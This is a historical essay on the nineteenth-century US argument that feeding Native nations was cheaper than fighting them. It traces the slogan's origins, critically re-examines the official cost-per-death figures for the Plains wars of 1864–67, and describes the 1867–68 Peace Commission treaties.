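# "Cheaper to feed than fight": the cost of war as an argument in US Indian policy

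## The Plains conflict and the choice between an army and an annuity

"Cheaper to feed than fight" sums up an argument that American officials made in the nineteenth century about the Native nations of the West, most insistently about those of the Great Plains in the 1860s and 1870s. They reasoned that cavalry and supply trains were expensive and seldom caught anyone, while beef and flour were cheap, so the government should feed these nations on land it reserved for them and keep troops out of the field. This is cost-based restraint, which means holding back from violence because it costs more than the alternative. The argument requires no goodwill toward the people it spares, and some of its best-known advocates showed little.

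### The Plains about 1860

The Plains stretch from the prairies beyond the Mississippi to the Rocky Mountains. Around 1860, the Lakota, the Teton division of the Sioux, held much of the north. The Cheyenne and Arapaho lived mainly between the Platte and Arkansas rivers, and the Kiowa and Comanche lived farther south. These nations all hunted buffalo on horseback and moved with the herds. Others, among them the Pawnee, Omaha, Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara, kept permanent villages along the rivers and grew corn.

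The Lakota were themselves conquerors. Richard White's *The Winning of the West* (1978) traces their advance, with their Yankton and Yanktonai kin, from about 1685 to 1876. In that period they came to control country from the Minnesota River to the head of the Yellowstone. Smallpox helped them because it emptied the crowded farming villages and did less harm to small wandering bands. Several of the nations they attacked, including the Pawnee, Crow and Omaha, never took up arms against the United States and feared the Sioux more.

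No one could buy peace from the Lakota with a single payment, because they had no central government and their seven tribes acted independently. White gives an example from 1803, when Black Bull, a leader of the Brulé Lakota, agreed to peace with the Poncas while a rival Brulé leader raided them for horses. The Poncas retaliated against the wrong village, Black Bull's, and the peace collapsed.

Traffic, and then settlement, brought these nations into conflict with the United States. The government had earlier moved eastern nations beyond the Mississippi and promised some of them that nobody would disturb them there. Edmund Danziger (1974), in *The Indian Office During the Civil War*, attributes the collapse of this policy to the Mexican cession of 1848, the discovery of gold in California and the Kansas–Nebraska Act of 1854, which opened those territories to settlers. Emigrants' cattle stripped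 the grass along the river roads, and the emigrants used up the timber for their fires. After gold was found in Colorado at the end of the 1850s, miners built towns on Cheyenne and Arapaho hunting land, and railway builders followed in the next decade. Hungry bands took livestock. Travellers and soldiers shot at bands that had taken nothing, and the fighting grew into the wars of 1864–67.

### Agents, annuities and rations

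The federal bureau responsible for this was the Office of Indian Affairs, or Indian Office, created in 1824 inside the War Department. Congress moved it to the new Interior Department in 1849 because, Danziger explains, officials expected it to extinguish Native title in the West more efficiently if it worked beside the General Land Office. A commissioner in Washington directed superintendents, each usually in charge of a territory, and the superintendents directed agents, each responsible for one or more nations. The agent's post was called the agency. By the 1850s the agent's main task was to run a reservation, land set apart for a Native nation. The Army could come to treat members of that nation who were outside the reservation as hostile.

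The agency distributed both annuities and rations. An annuity was a yearly payment in money or goods that the government owed under a treaty, usually in return for land. A ration was food, chiefly beef and flour, that the government issued to people on or near a reservation. The slogan about feeding blurs this distinction, which favours the government because annuities were payments for purchases, and the prices were low. In the Office of Indian Affairs' *Report of Commissioner of Indian Affairs* for 1859, Commissioner Alfred Greenwood calculated that twelve new treaties, most of them with nations in Oregon and Washington Territory, had added almost 59 million acres to the public domain at about 5.6 cents an acre. The total was some $3.3 million, close to what his bureau drew from the Treasury in the previous fiscal year. Greenwood nonetheless blamed large money annuities for "fostering idleness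 and want of thrift".

The agent had no force of his own to carry out his duties. When intruders entered a reservation, he had to ask the Army to remove them, and the Army answered to a different department. Danziger's account of the Nez Perce, whose country lay in the Pacific Northwest, shows how this arrangement could fail. After prospectors found gold there in 1860, the Nez Perce agreed to open the northern part of their reservation to miners in return for a promise of troops to protect the rest. About fifteen thousand miners overran the south as well. Major Jacob Rinearson, whose cavalry was nearby, refused the agent's requests to expel them, saying he lacked instructions and men. His commanding general overruled him, but there were still too few troops. In 1863 one faction of the nation signed away about nine-tenths of the land.

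### Putting a price on the two policies

Comparisons between the cost of fighting and the cost of paying are as old as the federal government. In his *Report on Several Indian Tribes* of 15 June 1789, Henry Knox, George Washington's secretary of war, considered two ways to quiet the frontier, where settlers and Native people were in conflict along the Wabash River. The government could raise an army, or it could recognise Native rights to the soil and pay for whatever land the nations gave up. Knox argued for the second. He estimated that managing the nations concerned and attaching them to the United States would cost on average $15,000 a year for fifty years, or $750,000 in all. He gave no figure for fifty years of "coercion and oppression", but judged that it would probably cost "a much greater sum of money".

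Six months later, Knox made the claim more strongly when writing about the southwestern frontier. *General Statement of Indian Policy* (rharless 2011), on the website of the War Department's early papers, quotes him on the "infinite economy" of conciliation over hostility. He also held that Native people possessed natural rights and owned their land until the United States lawfully acquired it. And he feared that if Washington stopped giving presents, the neighbouring European colonies would give them instead and win the nations over. That fear was reasonable in 1790, but by 1860 no European power was competing for the friendship of the Cheyenne or the Kiowa.

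The classic statement of this argument on the Plains came from Thomas Fitzpatrick, a former fur trapper who became agent for the nations of the upper Platte and Arkansas in 1846. He had helped to arrange the Fort Laramie treaty of 1851, in which the Lakota, Cheyenne, Arapaho and others accepted roads and military posts in return for $50,000 a year in goods. The negotiators had promised the goods for fifty years, but the Senate cut the term to ten, with a possible five more. In his report for 1853, Fitzpatrick told his superiors that they must choose between an army and an annuity. He said the government must either offer these nations more than they could gain by plunder or keep a force on the spot strong enough to stop them. He thought a compromise between the two would fail.

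Fitzpatrick argued more from incentives than from budgets. By his reasoning, an annuity had to be worth more than plunder or the money would be wasted. Sam Houston, then a senator for Texas, argued directly from the budget. In a speech printed in *The Writings of Sam Houston, Volume V*, he invited the Senate to withdraw every garrison from Texas and New Mexico, add up what it saved on supplies and transport, and spend that sum on the Native nations. He promised that with this money "you can civilize every Indian east of the Rocky Mountains," but gave no figures to support the claim.

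### Who said it

Writers usually credit the slogan to Brigham Young, who led the Mormon settlers of Utah, west of the Plains, and served the federal government as governor and superintendent of Indian affairs. Howard Christy (1978), in *Open Hand and Mailed Fist*, accepts that Young held the policy but disputes its reputation for kindness, and the dates support him. In January 1850 Young ordered the militia to kill the men of the hostile Ute bands in Utah Valley and to spare women and children who "behave themselves". Two weeks later militiamen killed about eleven warriors the morning after they had surrendered with their families. In June 1851 another expedition, near Tooele, killed eleven more people without losing anyone.

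While that expedition was forming, Daniel Wells, the militia's commander, called off most of it, complaining that chasing raiders could take more time and money than the stolen property was worth. Three weeks later, in July 1851, Young wrote to Lorin Farr, a settler in Ogden, that it was "hundreds and thousands of dollars cheaper to pay such losses" than to raise an expedition. Christy treats this letter as the first appearance of the famous saying, though Young was comparing the cost of a campaign with the price of some stolen horses, not with the cost of feeding anyone.

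Young later extended his argument to food. In the *Address of His Excellency Governor Brigham Young* of 11 December 1854, he told Utah's legislature that it was "more economical, and less expensive, to feed and clothe, than to fight them". He added that this held whether or not one owed any humanity to "so degraded and ignorant a race of people", which made the case for restraint explicitly one of cost. A wording nearer to the proverb comes from an 1856 sermon in the *Journal of Discourses*, a printed collection of Mormon addresses, whose speaker called it "much easier, cheaper, and in every way better to feed than to fight them". The speaker refers to "brother Brigham", so he was not Young, and he recalls founding the town of Parowan, which suggests he was the apostle George A. Smith. Young used nearly the same words in an official letter to Commissioner James Denver on 12 September 1857,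 writing that it was "far cheaper to feed and clothe the Indians than to fight them". The phrase appears again in a later volume of the *Journal of Discourses*, as a commonplace that needs no argument.

In the spring of 1851, before Young made the argument, Redick McKee, George Barbour and Oliver Wozencraft, federal commissioners who were making treaties in California, told Washington that money would go further on feeding the nations there than on fighting them. The slogan came from several people, and Young's contribution was to repeat it for years from a position of authority.

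### Three claims in one sentence

The saying combines three claims that can be true or false independently: that war is expensive, that feeding is cheap, and that feeding brings peace.

The 1856 preacher reminded his audience that the Florida war against the Seminoles had killed thousands of people and cost some twenty million dollars, and that the government had still bought peace with presents at the end. Young made the point more generally in writing to Denver. He said that in nine cases out of ten, presents followed the fighting, and the same presents given earlier might have prevented it. By that reasoning, giving presents first is cheaper whatever the war costs, because a government that fights first pays for the war and then for the presents as well.

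But the calculation holds only if the enemy is still strong enough after the war to need buying off, as the Seminoles were. The Utes of Utah Valley were in a much weaker position, and the militia lost one man in the two-day battle there in February 1850. Wells complained that people were hard to find, but he had little trouble defeating them once he found them. The cost of searching depends on distance, horses and knowledge of the country, all of which can change.

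In Utah, the cost of feeding Indians fell largely on the settlers, whose gifts of beef, flour and clothing Young described to the legislature as "a severe tax and burden upon the people". Everyone agreed that food cost less than war, but officials in Washington were not eager to pay for it. Federal money came late and in small amounts, about $173,000 for the territory between 1853 and the middle of 1858, or less than $35,000 a year. The superintendency protested that $10,000 a year could achieve nothing permanent and asked for between $70,000 and $100,000. In 1857 Young again asked for larger appropriations for presents. Replying for the Office of Indian Affairs that November, Denver blamed Young's own conduct for his difficulties and reminded him of his duty to keep spending within the sums Congress had voted.

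Feeding people at low cost could also mean feeding them too little. After the Dakota war of 1862 in Minnesota, the government moved more than three thousand Dakota and Winnebago people to Crow Creek, on the Missouri, where drought killed the corn. The Indian Office hauled flour and meat overland from Minnesota and, Danziger writes, served a stew that included the heads and entrails of cattle. There was too little of it, and by January 1864 officials had to let hunters leave the reservation to prevent starvation. Any estimate of the cost of feeding people also leaves out why they needed food. In Utah, flour replaced a living that the settlers had taken from the Utes. Christy points out that the settlers' grain fields had ruined the grassland that fed them.

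The claim that feeding brings peace is the weakest of the three, though Young believed it. Wilford Woodruff, a Mormon apostle, recorded in his journal, now among the Wilford Woodruff Papers, Young's remark in the late 1850s that Native people would kill far fewer settlers if the settlers fed them and treated them kindly. Yet Young's own letter to Denver attributes much of the killing on the California road to revenge rather than hunger. A company of several hundred returning Californians had shot at every Native person they saw, and the survivors attacked the next travellers. Presents made this worse, because Utah's settlers gave out food and tobacco along the road, and people who came to it expecting more were shot at by strangers. Young therefore asked first for the shooting to stop, second for money for presents, and third for troops to stay away. He had his own reasons for the third request,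 since a federal force was then marching on Utah.

Annuities could also fail to discourage trouble because their distribution rewarded the bands most able to cause it. An Army officer in Dakota Territory, whose report appears in *Series I Volume XLI-I Serial 83* of the official records of the Civil War, called the annuity system a "grand humbug". A fair division would have given each man a spoonful of sugar and a strip of cloth an inch wide. In practice the strongest and boldest bands, "often the worst Indians", took the largest share, and everyone else resented it.

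Fitzpatrick had asked the government to choose between an army and an annuity, but Young never relied on food alone. In an 1854 letter to Colonel Thomas Kane, which Christy quotes, he described his policy as feeding and clothing the Native people of the territory and then, if they became "hostile beyond endurance", chastising them.

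## What the wars of 1864–1867 cost, and the figure per Indian killed

Fitzpatrick and Young had no bill from a major Plains war to prove their argument that fighting cost more than feeding. The fighting of 1864–67 produced several, and officials drew from them the memorable figure of a million dollars for each Indian killed. In July 1867, according to Oman's *The Beginning of the End* (2002), some senators were already saying that each death in the current campaign was costing nearly $1 million and that defending the frontier took another $1–2 million a week. Many feared a bill of nearly $100 million by the end of the year. John Henderson of Missouri told the Senate that "if we can make peace with the Indians we had better do it."

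### The official estimates

The main estimates come from two documents of 1868. The first is the January report of the Indian Peace Commission, a body of civilians and generals that Congress created in July 1867 to end the fighting by treaty. Nathaniel Taylor, the commissioner of Indian affairs, presided over the commission. He made his own case in the second document, his annual report that November.

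Both documents describe a war with the Cheyenne that drew in the Arapaho, Kiowa, Comanche and many Lakota. On 12 April 1864 a Colorado rancher named Ripley accused some Indians of taking his stock. A lieutenant went after them, tried to disarm a party of Cheyenne and lost the fight that followed. In May Major Downing surprised a Cheyenne village at Cedar Bluffs, north of the South Platte. He testified that his men killed about 26 people and took no prisoners. That autumn Black Kettle and other chiefs asked for peace, and officers at Fort Lyon promised their people protection. On 29 November Colonel John Chivington's Colorado volunteers attacked those people in their camp on Sand Creek. Fighting continued until a treaty in October 1865.

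The Indian Peace Commission put the cost of the war that followed Sand Creek at $30 million. The commissioners wrote that the war drew 8,000 troops away from the Civil War in the spring and summer of 1865. The year's campaign killed "fifteen or twenty Indians" at more than a million dollars each, while hundreds of soldiers died. Taylor, in the Office of Indian Affairs' *Annual report of the Commissioner of Indian Affairs, for the year 1868*, raised the cost of the war to "probably not less than $40,000,000" without explaining the extra $10 million.

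Taylor also described the war of 1867, which began after General Winfield Hancock burned a Cheyenne and Lakota village on Pawnee Fork, in Kansas, that April. By Taylor's count, the United States lost over 300 soldiers and citizens and several million dollars, and killed, "it is believed, six Indians, and no more". The commissioners had given the same number after meeting the Cheyenne in council, and said they were "forced to believe" it. But elsewhere in their report they describe troops hunting the Cheyenne that year and "killing them wherever they could find them", which is hard to reconcile with six deaths.

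Neither document supports the Senate's figure of $100 million. Taylor had no reason to play down the cost of fighting, yet he wrote only of "several millions" for Kansas and "many millions" for a separate war with the Lakota over the Powder River country.

### Redoing the division

The commissioners could have claimed a higher figure from their own numbers, since $30 million divided by fifteen or twenty deaths is $1.5–2 million per death. But they compared the cost of a whole war with the deaths of one season, leaving out the people Downing's men killed at Cedar Bluffs and everyone who died at Sand Creek.

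Taylor counted 120 dead at Sand Creek, "mostly women and children". Modern counts are higher. The National Park Service's *Sand Creek Massacre National Historic Site* gives more than 230 dead in a village of about 700, killed by some 675 soldiers over seven hours. The agency's *Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2023) gives about 160. The table adds the missing deaths in stages, using the higher modern count in its last row.

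| Deaths included | Number | Cost per death if the war cost $30 million | Cost per death if it cost $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1865 campaign only | 15–20 | $1.5–2 million | $2–2.7 million |
| With Cedar Bluffs | 41–46 | $650,000–730,000 | $870,000–980,000 |
| With Cedar Bluffs and Sand Creek (Taylor's 120) | 161–166 | $181,000–186,000 | $241,000–248,000 |
| With Cedar Bluffs and Sand Creek (Park Service's 230) | 271–276 | $109,000–111,000 | $145,000–148,000 |

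Whether the added deaths belong in the sum depends on when the war began. Taylor dated it from the quarrel over Ripley's stock in April 1864 and described it as "culminating" at Sand Creek, so his $40 million covers both attacks and his count of the dead should too. The commissioners' word "ensued" implies that the war started after Sand Creek, but they also wrote that it had lasted "nearly two years" when the treaty ended it in October 1865. A war that started after Sand Creek would have lasted less than eleven months. Their $30 million therefore probably covers the longer war as well, and a fair figure is somewhere between $100,000 and $250,000 for each person killed.

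Even if the war did begin after Sand Creek, fifteen or twenty deaths is probably too few. An Army report on the fight at Mud Springs in February 1865, reprinted in MTGenWeb's *Yellowstone County History*, puts the warriors' loss in that fight alone at thirty or more. The officer who wrote it admitted he could not be certain, because the warriors carried off their dead and wounded at once. He also had an incentive to guess high, and his "loss" may include wounded men. But officials in Washington, looking back on the summer of 1865, put the number of warriors killed at no more than "a few hundred", an upper limit many times the commissioners' count.

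The cost estimates are no more reliable than the death counts. In December 1866 the War Department had sent Congress an account of its spending on Indian hostilities in 1864–65. The account, the House of Representatives' *Letter from the Secretary of War*, included reports from the Army's quartermaster, commissary and paymaster. Neither Taylor nor the commissioners cite it where they give their totals.

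A rough check is still possible using the cost of a regiment on the Plains, which officials at the time put at about $2 million a year. If the 8,000 troops made up eight regiments, they would have cost $24 million for the full eighteen months from April 1864 to October 1865, but they were not there for all of that time. Colorado's volunteers and the existing garrisons would add to the total. Thirty million dollars is therefore plausible, if generous, while forty million would require a much larger force than the 8,000.

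Taylor claimed that the Indians killed in the Florida war against the Seminoles, the Sioux war of 1852–54 and the Cheyenne war had cost "on a fair average about a million of dollars each." This contradicts his own figures. He put the total cost of the three wars at $110 million to $130 million, which at a million dollars per death would mean at most 130 deaths, and he had counted 120 at Sand Creek alone. The casualty lists in the 1890 census, which Access Genealogy reproduces, record 540 Seminoles killed in Florida. Taylor put the cost of that war at $50 million, or about $93,000 for each of those deaths.

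### Why campaigns cost so much

The attack on Sand Creek was itself cheap. A later Commissioner of Indian Affairs put the cost of a soldier at $1,000 a year. At that rate, Chivington's 675 men would have cost $675,000 for a full year, or about $2,900 for each of the 230 people they killed. The soldiers found the village easily because the commander at Fort Lyon had told its people to move closer to the fort. In the campaigns of 1865 and 1867, the Army spent most of its money searching for Indians and guarding places they might attack.

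Supply was the largest difficulty. Wagons carried most of what the troops ate and fired, and the Army's quartermasters hired private contractors to run them, paying them for each hundred pounds carried a hundred miles. The Kansas Historical Society describes trains of twenty-five wagons, usually drawn by oxen, which lived on grass better than mules did and which raiders did not want. Readex's *Much Ado about the "Doolittle Report"* explains that costs multiplied because raiders attacked the trains, which then needed escorts. The escorts needed posts at regular intervals along the road, and each post needed its own wagon trains. Animals died on the way for lack of food and water. The Army therefore spent much of its effort supplying itself before it could pursue raiders.

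In 1865 troops were also guarding some 3,500 miles of overland road and escorting every daily coach. The peace commissioners described war parties attacking railway crews hundreds of miles apart on the same day. On 17 June 1867 General William Tecumseh Sherman, who commanded the Army on the Plains, wrote to the secretary of war that "fifty hostile Indians will checkmate three thousand soldiers." In the letter, which Oman quotes, he explained that if even fifty Indians stayed between the Arkansas and the Platte, the Army would have to guard every stage station, train and railway working party.

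At $1,000 a soldier, Sherman's three thousand would cost $3 million a year, or $60,000 for each of the fifty warriors, even without any fighting. The size of the guard depended on the length of the road and hardly at all on the number of people who threatened it. Taylor cited this expense as a reason for peace, but Sherman saw it as a reason to get the Indians out of the country between the rivers as soon as possible. He thought it made "little difference" whether commissioners coaxed them out or soldiers killed them.

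Soldiers who went looking for an enemy usually failed to find one. The morning after the villagers fled from Pawnee Fork, and before Hancock ordered the burning, George Custer's cavalry set out in pursuit. They crossed a vast area and saw no hostile Indians. On the Powder River road to the Montana goldfields, the Lakota and their allies came to the Army's posts. According to Sherman's 1867 report, excerpted by RootsWeb, Fort Phil Kearny had a garrison of 411 men in December 1866 and sent an armed escort with its timber wagons. On 21 December warriors attacked the wagons, and Captain William Fetterman led out a relief party of about eighty men. The warriors killed the whole party. The peace commissioners observed that the garrisons could get wood and hay only "at the end of a battle", and that emigrants could not use the road the forts were there to protect.

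Some of the expense in 1865 was no guide to the cost of the next campaign, because it came from the timing of the Indian war. The Civil War had just ended, and the government was disbanding its volunteers while still sending them west. Three Illinois regiments marched from Fort Leavenworth to within ten miles of Fort Kearny, in Nebraska, before they received orders to turn back and disband.

### Forty years, and a century

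Taylor also wrote that it would "not surprise" him if an examination showed that, over the previous forty years, the war policy had cost close to $500 million and civil management less than $60 million, including annuities, presents and payments for land. Both figures were guesses, and the second looks too low. It implies an average of less than $1.5 million a year, but the Indian Office had drawn more than twice that in one year in the late 1850s. The wars for which Taylor gave costs add up to $130 million at most. His $500 million probably included the ordinary upkeep of troops in the West, since he argued that military management meant paying for "a large standing army in the Indian country" even without a war.

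The 1890 census included a fuller calculation. It started with the Army's total spending from 1789 to June 1890, about $4.73 billion, and subtracted $3.51 billion for the wars with Britain and Mexico, the Civil War and Reconstruction. It charged two-thirds of the remaining $1.21 billion, or $807 million, to Indian wars and related service. The civil administration of Indian affairs had cost another $260 million since 1776, for a total of about $1.07 billion. By this reckoning the military side cost about three times as much as the civil side, while Taylor had put it at more than eight times as much.

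The census total does not show what the Cheyenne war cost, because the compilers deducted Army spending from 1861 to 1870 to exclude the Civil War and Reconstruction, and so also excluded the wars of 1864–67. Their two-thirds share is also arbitrary. A few lines earlier they call it "at least three-fourths", which would have added $101 million. They support the two-thirds figure by noting that 66 per cent of the Army was stationed in Indian country in 1890, a single year near the end of the period. Their one independent check is the secretary of war's 1882 report that Indian wars had cost $203 million over the previous ten years, or about $20 million a year.

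Taylor's total and the census total share a more serious weakness as arguments for feeding. An argument that peace saves money should count only the spending that peace would avoid, and a country that keeps an army pays its soldiers whether they fight or not. Taylor believed that under good civil management the government could dispense with the western Army and save its whole cost. But if Congress kept the regiments, peace would save only the extra freight, the lost horses and the pay of volunteers, which is far less than $500 million.

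The census compilers also estimated that about 30,000 Indians and 19,000 white people had died in the Indian wars since 1789, and thought it safe to raise the Indian figure by half to account for bodies that nobody found. Dividing $807 million by 30,000 gives about $27,000 for each Native death. That is somewhat too low, since the deaths include those of the 1860s and the costs do not, but the corrected figure would still be far below a million dollars. The estimates also contradict Taylor's claim that 25 whites died for each Indian killed. For actions between regular troops and Indians from 1866 to 1891, the compilers recorded 4,363 Indians and 1,452 whites killed, or about three Indians for each white person.

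### Who gained from high figures

Taylor wrote his 1868 report to oppose the proposed transfer of his bureau back to the War Department. He wanted Congress to create a separate department of Indian affairs instead, with a seat in the cabinet, and a higher estimate of the cost of war helped his case. He warned that the transfer could add $50–150 million a year in expenses. Even the low end of that range exceeded his own figure for the cost of the entire Cheyenne war. His successors also found high totals useful. A later Commissioner of Indian Affairs, defending the money spent on Indian schools, took the census figure of $807 million, added pensions and payments to the states, and compared the resulting $845 million with $240 million for the education and care of Indian children.

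The commissioners' figure of $30 million is more credible than Taylor's figures because the commission included Sherman and other generals, who had little to gain from calling the Army's campaigns useless. But the commission as a whole had an interest in showing that force had failed, since Congress had appointed it to try treaties and it was asking the Senate to ratify the ones it had made.

Many people on the frontier gained from war spending. Treasury money for a campaign went to freight contractors and volunteers, and since 1828 the federal government had repaid states and territories for what they spent on fighting Indians. The census compilers put these repayments at about $10 million. The total includes $17,650.98 to Nevada for the "White Pine" war of 1875, which the compilers call "merely a scare and a stampede", since the troops never caught up with anyone.

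The cost of a war restrains only the people who have to pay for it, and the federal government paid for the war that followed Sand Creek. Before Sand Creek, Major Edward Wynkoop, then in command at Fort Lyon, brought seven chiefs to Denver to ask for peace. By Wynkoop's sworn account, Colorado's governor replied that the 3rd Colorado regiment had been raised to kill Indians, "and Indians they must kill".

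### Extermination and subjugation

Using his figure of a million dollars per Indian killed, Taylor calculated what it would cost "to exterminate (not merely subjugate)" 300,000 Indians. At one killed a month, he wrote, it would take 25,000 years, cost $300 billion and kill 7.5 million whites. His multiplication is correct, but his inputs are poor. He placed all 300,000 on the western plains and mountains, although he gave that number on the first page of the same report as the Native population of the whole country outside Alaska, including settled nations such as the Cherokee. His rate of one death a month also leaves out the Indians killed at Sand Creek.

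Taylor was mocking a policy that some of his contemporaries discussed seriously. His sum works as mockery because it shows that no government would pay what it would cost an army to kill a scattered people one at a time. He wrote that extermination by arms was "simply an absurdity" unless the Army could gather Indians in large masses under the protection of the flag and butcher them, as Chivington had done.

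Subjugation, which means ending a people's power to resist, is a different aim, and the cost per death is almost irrelevant to it. An army can subdue people by destroying their food and shelter while killing few of them. When Hancock burned about 300 lodges at Pawnee Fork, the villagers had already fled, and they lost everything they had left behind. The cost that matters for this aim is the total a government must spend before resistance stops. By that measure the campaigns against the Cheyenne were a bad bargain, because the government had spent $30 million or more by 1865 and was fighting the Cheyenne again in 1867.

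Taylor's own report describes a war with a different result. Three of the Army's four campaigns against the Navajo in New Mexico failed. In the fourth, Kit Carson's troops starved the Navajo into surrender. Taylor complained that the war had cost "many millions", but it ended Navajo resistance, and he explained this without referring to the number of Navajo killed.

The government kept paying after the Navajo surrendered. The Army moved them to Bosque Redondo, a reservation on the Pecos River, where the land proved unsuitable and the government had to support them at what Taylor called "heavy expense". In June 1868 Sherman and another peace commissioner, Samuel Tappan, signed a treaty that let the Navajo go home.

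## The Peace Commission of 1867–68 and its case for treaties

The treaty that let the Navajo go home was one of eight that the Indian Peace Commission made between October 1867 and July 1868. The commission came out of a four-day Senate debate about money in July 1867. As Oman recounts, senators agreed that peace was cheaper than war when each Indian killed seemed to cost a million dollars, but they disagreed about what should follow. Samuel Pomeroy of Kansas thought Indians must accept "the march of civilization" or die out. John Henderson, who sponsored the bill to create the commission, wanted peace if he could get it, but said that if only extermination would do, the Indian's "termination must come."

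### The Act of 20 July 1867

U.S. Congress' *An Act to establish Peace with certain Hostile Indian Tribes* instructed the commissioners to call together the chiefs of the nations at war, find out why they were fighting, and make treaties for the Senate to approve. They also had to choose one or more districts that could hold every nation east of the Rocky Mountains not already living peacefully on a permanent reservation. The land had to be good enough for these nations to support themselves by farming and herding, and it had to lie clear of the highways and four named railroad routes. The commissioners later summarised their aims as removing the causes of war, securing the frontier settlements and the Pacific railroads, and suggesting a plan for "the civilization of the Indians".

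Congress voted $150,000 for this work and another $300,000 to feed "friendly Indians" who left the hostile bands. If the talks failed, the secretary of war could take on up to 4,000 mounted volunteers, whom the commissioners described as four regiments. Officials allowed $2 million a year for a regiment on the Plains, so that force would have cost $8 million a year, almost eighteen times what Congress was spending on the attempt at peace.

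Congress named four civilians to the commission: Taylor, the commissioner of Indian affairs; Henderson; Samuel Tappan, who had chaired an inquiry into Sand Creek; and John Sanborn, a lawyer and retired officer who had helped investigate Fetterman's defeat. The president added three generals: Sherman, Alfred Terry and William Harney. When the president called Sherman back to Washington that autumn, General Christopher Augur replaced him, and later stayed on as an eighth member. Because Sherman could give orders to the Army's post commanders and Taylor to the agents, both departments for once sent the same invitation to the same people.

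### North Platte, Medicine Lodge and Fort Laramie

The commissioners held their first important council in September at North Platte, Nebraska, with Lakota and Northern Cheyenne bands. Most of the people there followed Spotted Tail, a Brulé leader known for his friendliness. Swift Bear, another Brulé chief, and the commission's own messengers had promised the bands ammunition for the winter hunt. Nobody had authorised the promise, but the commissioners kept it and were severely criticised for doing so. "To give one of these Indians powder and ball is to give him meat," the Indian Peace Commission explained. The bands went to the Republican River, killed enough game to live on for much of the winter, and by the commissioners' account harmed no one. Ammunition was a cheap substitute for beef only while there was game to hunt, and the commissioners could see that the game was disappearing.

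In October the commissioners met more than 5,000 people at Medicine Lodge Creek in southern Kansas. Henderson offered the Kiowa, Comanche and Plains Apache a reservation in what is now Oklahoma, with houses, schools, cattle and farm tools. The Kiowa leader Satanta answered that he loved "to roam over the wide prairie" and was disgusted by the thought of a reservation. Other chiefs said they wanted peace but also wanted to stay where they were. The three tribes still signed on 21 October. Oman attributes this largely to the gifts, worth tens of thousands of dollars, and doubts that they would have signed without a promise that they could keep hunting south of the Arkansas River while the buffalo lasted. The Cheyenne had camped forty miles away for two weeks, watching for a trick. They and the Arapaho signed on 28 October.

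The commissioners found only the Crow, who had not been at war, at Fort Laramie in November. Red Cloud, the Oglala Lakota leader fighting to close the Powder River road, or Bozeman Trail, stayed away. He sent word that he would stop fighting when the garrisons left Forts Phil Kearny and C. F. Smith. In March 1868 General Ulysses Grant, who commanded the Army, told Sherman to prepare to give up the posts and to "make all the capital with the Indians that can be made" from doing so. Giving them up was a smaller loss to the government because the fighting had already closed the road to emigrants. The commissioners had also heard of a better route to Montana that left the Pacific railroad farther west, and the Lakota did not object to it.

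The Brulé signed at Fort Laramie on 29 April 1868, and some Oglala, Miniconjou and Yanktonai followed in May. At Fort Rice, on the upper Missouri, three commissioners planned to have the finished text read out in July, let the chiefs speak, and then tell them to make their marks. The Hunkpapa leader Gall told the commissioners, "if we make peace, you will not hold it." Red Cloud waited for the soldiers to leave. They marched out of Fort C. F. Smith on 29 July, and he burned it the next morning. By early August the Army had left the other two forts on the road. Attacks went on through September, and Red Cloud signed only in November, after his autumn hunt.

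### What the government owed under the treaties

All the treaties in the table provided for the same clothing once a year for thirty years. Each male over fourteen was to get a woollen suit made up of a coat, pantaloons, a flannel shirt, a hat and a pair of home-made socks. Each female over twelve was to get a flannel skirt or the material for one, a pair of woollen hose, and twelve yards each of calico and plain cotton cloth. Younger children were to get a pair of hose and enough flannel and cotton for a suit. The *Treaty with the Kiowa and Comanche* (1867), the *Treaty with the Cheyenne Indians* (1867) and the *Treaty with the Sioux* (1868) had different terms on money and food.

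| Nations | Yearly sum for other goods, for thirty years | Food ration | Senate approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiowa and Comanche | $25,000 in all | None | 25 July 1868 |
| Cheyenne and Arapaho | $20,000 in all | None | 25 July 1868 |
| Lakota and other Sioux | $10 for each person who hunted, $20 for each who farmed | One pound of meat and one pound of flour a day for four years | 16 February 1869 |

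The Kiowa and Comanche also had to share their goods with the Plains Apache, under the separate *Treaty with the Kiowa, Comanche, and Apache* (1867). The commissioners counted 14,800 Kiowa and Comanche, so $25,000 came to about $1.70 a person. The Lakota, who had closed a road and destroyed a detachment of soldiers, got much better terms, with $10 for each person who continued to hunt.

The Lakota food ration went only to people over the age of four who had settled permanently on the reservation and kept the treaty, and it would stop before the four years were up if they could feed themselves. A family that lived peacefully by hunting got clothes and ten dollars a person but no beef. The government therefore gave the ration in return for settlement, not for peace alone. The agency was to be on the Missouri River, where, Oman notes, the commissioners expected supplies to arrive more cheaply.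 Many Lakota did not want to live there, and most apparently did not learn the treaty's full terms until Red Cloud visited Washington in 1870.

In return the signatories gave up the right to live permanently outside their reservations and promised not to oppose the railroads. The Lakota kept the right to hunt north of the North Platte and on the Republican River as long as there were enough buffalo "to justify the chase". The government recognised the country between the North Platte and the Big Horn Mountains as "unceded Indian territory", closed to white settlers. It also agreed to abandon the forts there and close the road within ninety days of peace with all the Sioux bands. Any later sale of reservation land would need the signatures of three-quarters of the adult men.

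### The report of January 1868

The commissioners reported to President Andrew Johnson on 7 January 1868, after the Medicine Lodge treaties and before the treaty with the Sioux. They argued for treaties on grounds of injustice, national honour and money, and gave most of their pages to injustice. They asked whether the United States had been "uniformly unjust" to Indians and answered "unhesitatingly yes". They thought this injustice explained the wars, reasoning that for Indians, as for anyone else, wars come from a sense of wrong, so the best way to avoid a war is to do no wrong.

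The Indian Peace Commission's best evidence was its inquiry into how Hancock came to march on the Cheyenne in 1867. An interpreter named Jones had sworn that he saw a Kiowa war party come home with 200 horses and the scalps of seventeen Black soldiers and one white man. The Army had no record of losing the soldiers. One of Jones's companions said that the whole statement was false and that he and another man had told the major at Fort Dodge so within days. The major admitted this to the commission, but he had never passed the correction to Hancock, who began organising his expedition soon after hearing Jones's story. Better information might have saved the government several million dollars. The case is less useful for showing that injustice causes war in general, since the main failure here was in checking a rumour.

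The argument from honour rested on broken treaties. In 1851 the United States had promised to protect the Cheyenne and Arapaho from its own citizens, but miners then built Denver on their land. An article in the 1861 treaty that took most of that land had the two nations ask, in gratitude for the "kind treatment" they had received, that Denver's residents be allowed to buy the site for $1.25 an acre. The commissioners were heavily sarcastic about this. Yet to satisfy honour they recommended collecting the nations east of the Rockies into two territories with compulsory schools. English would replace their "barbarous dialects", and the boundaries between nations would disappear. The commissioners called the older men's plea to be left to hunt "irresistible", but explained why that way of life could not last.

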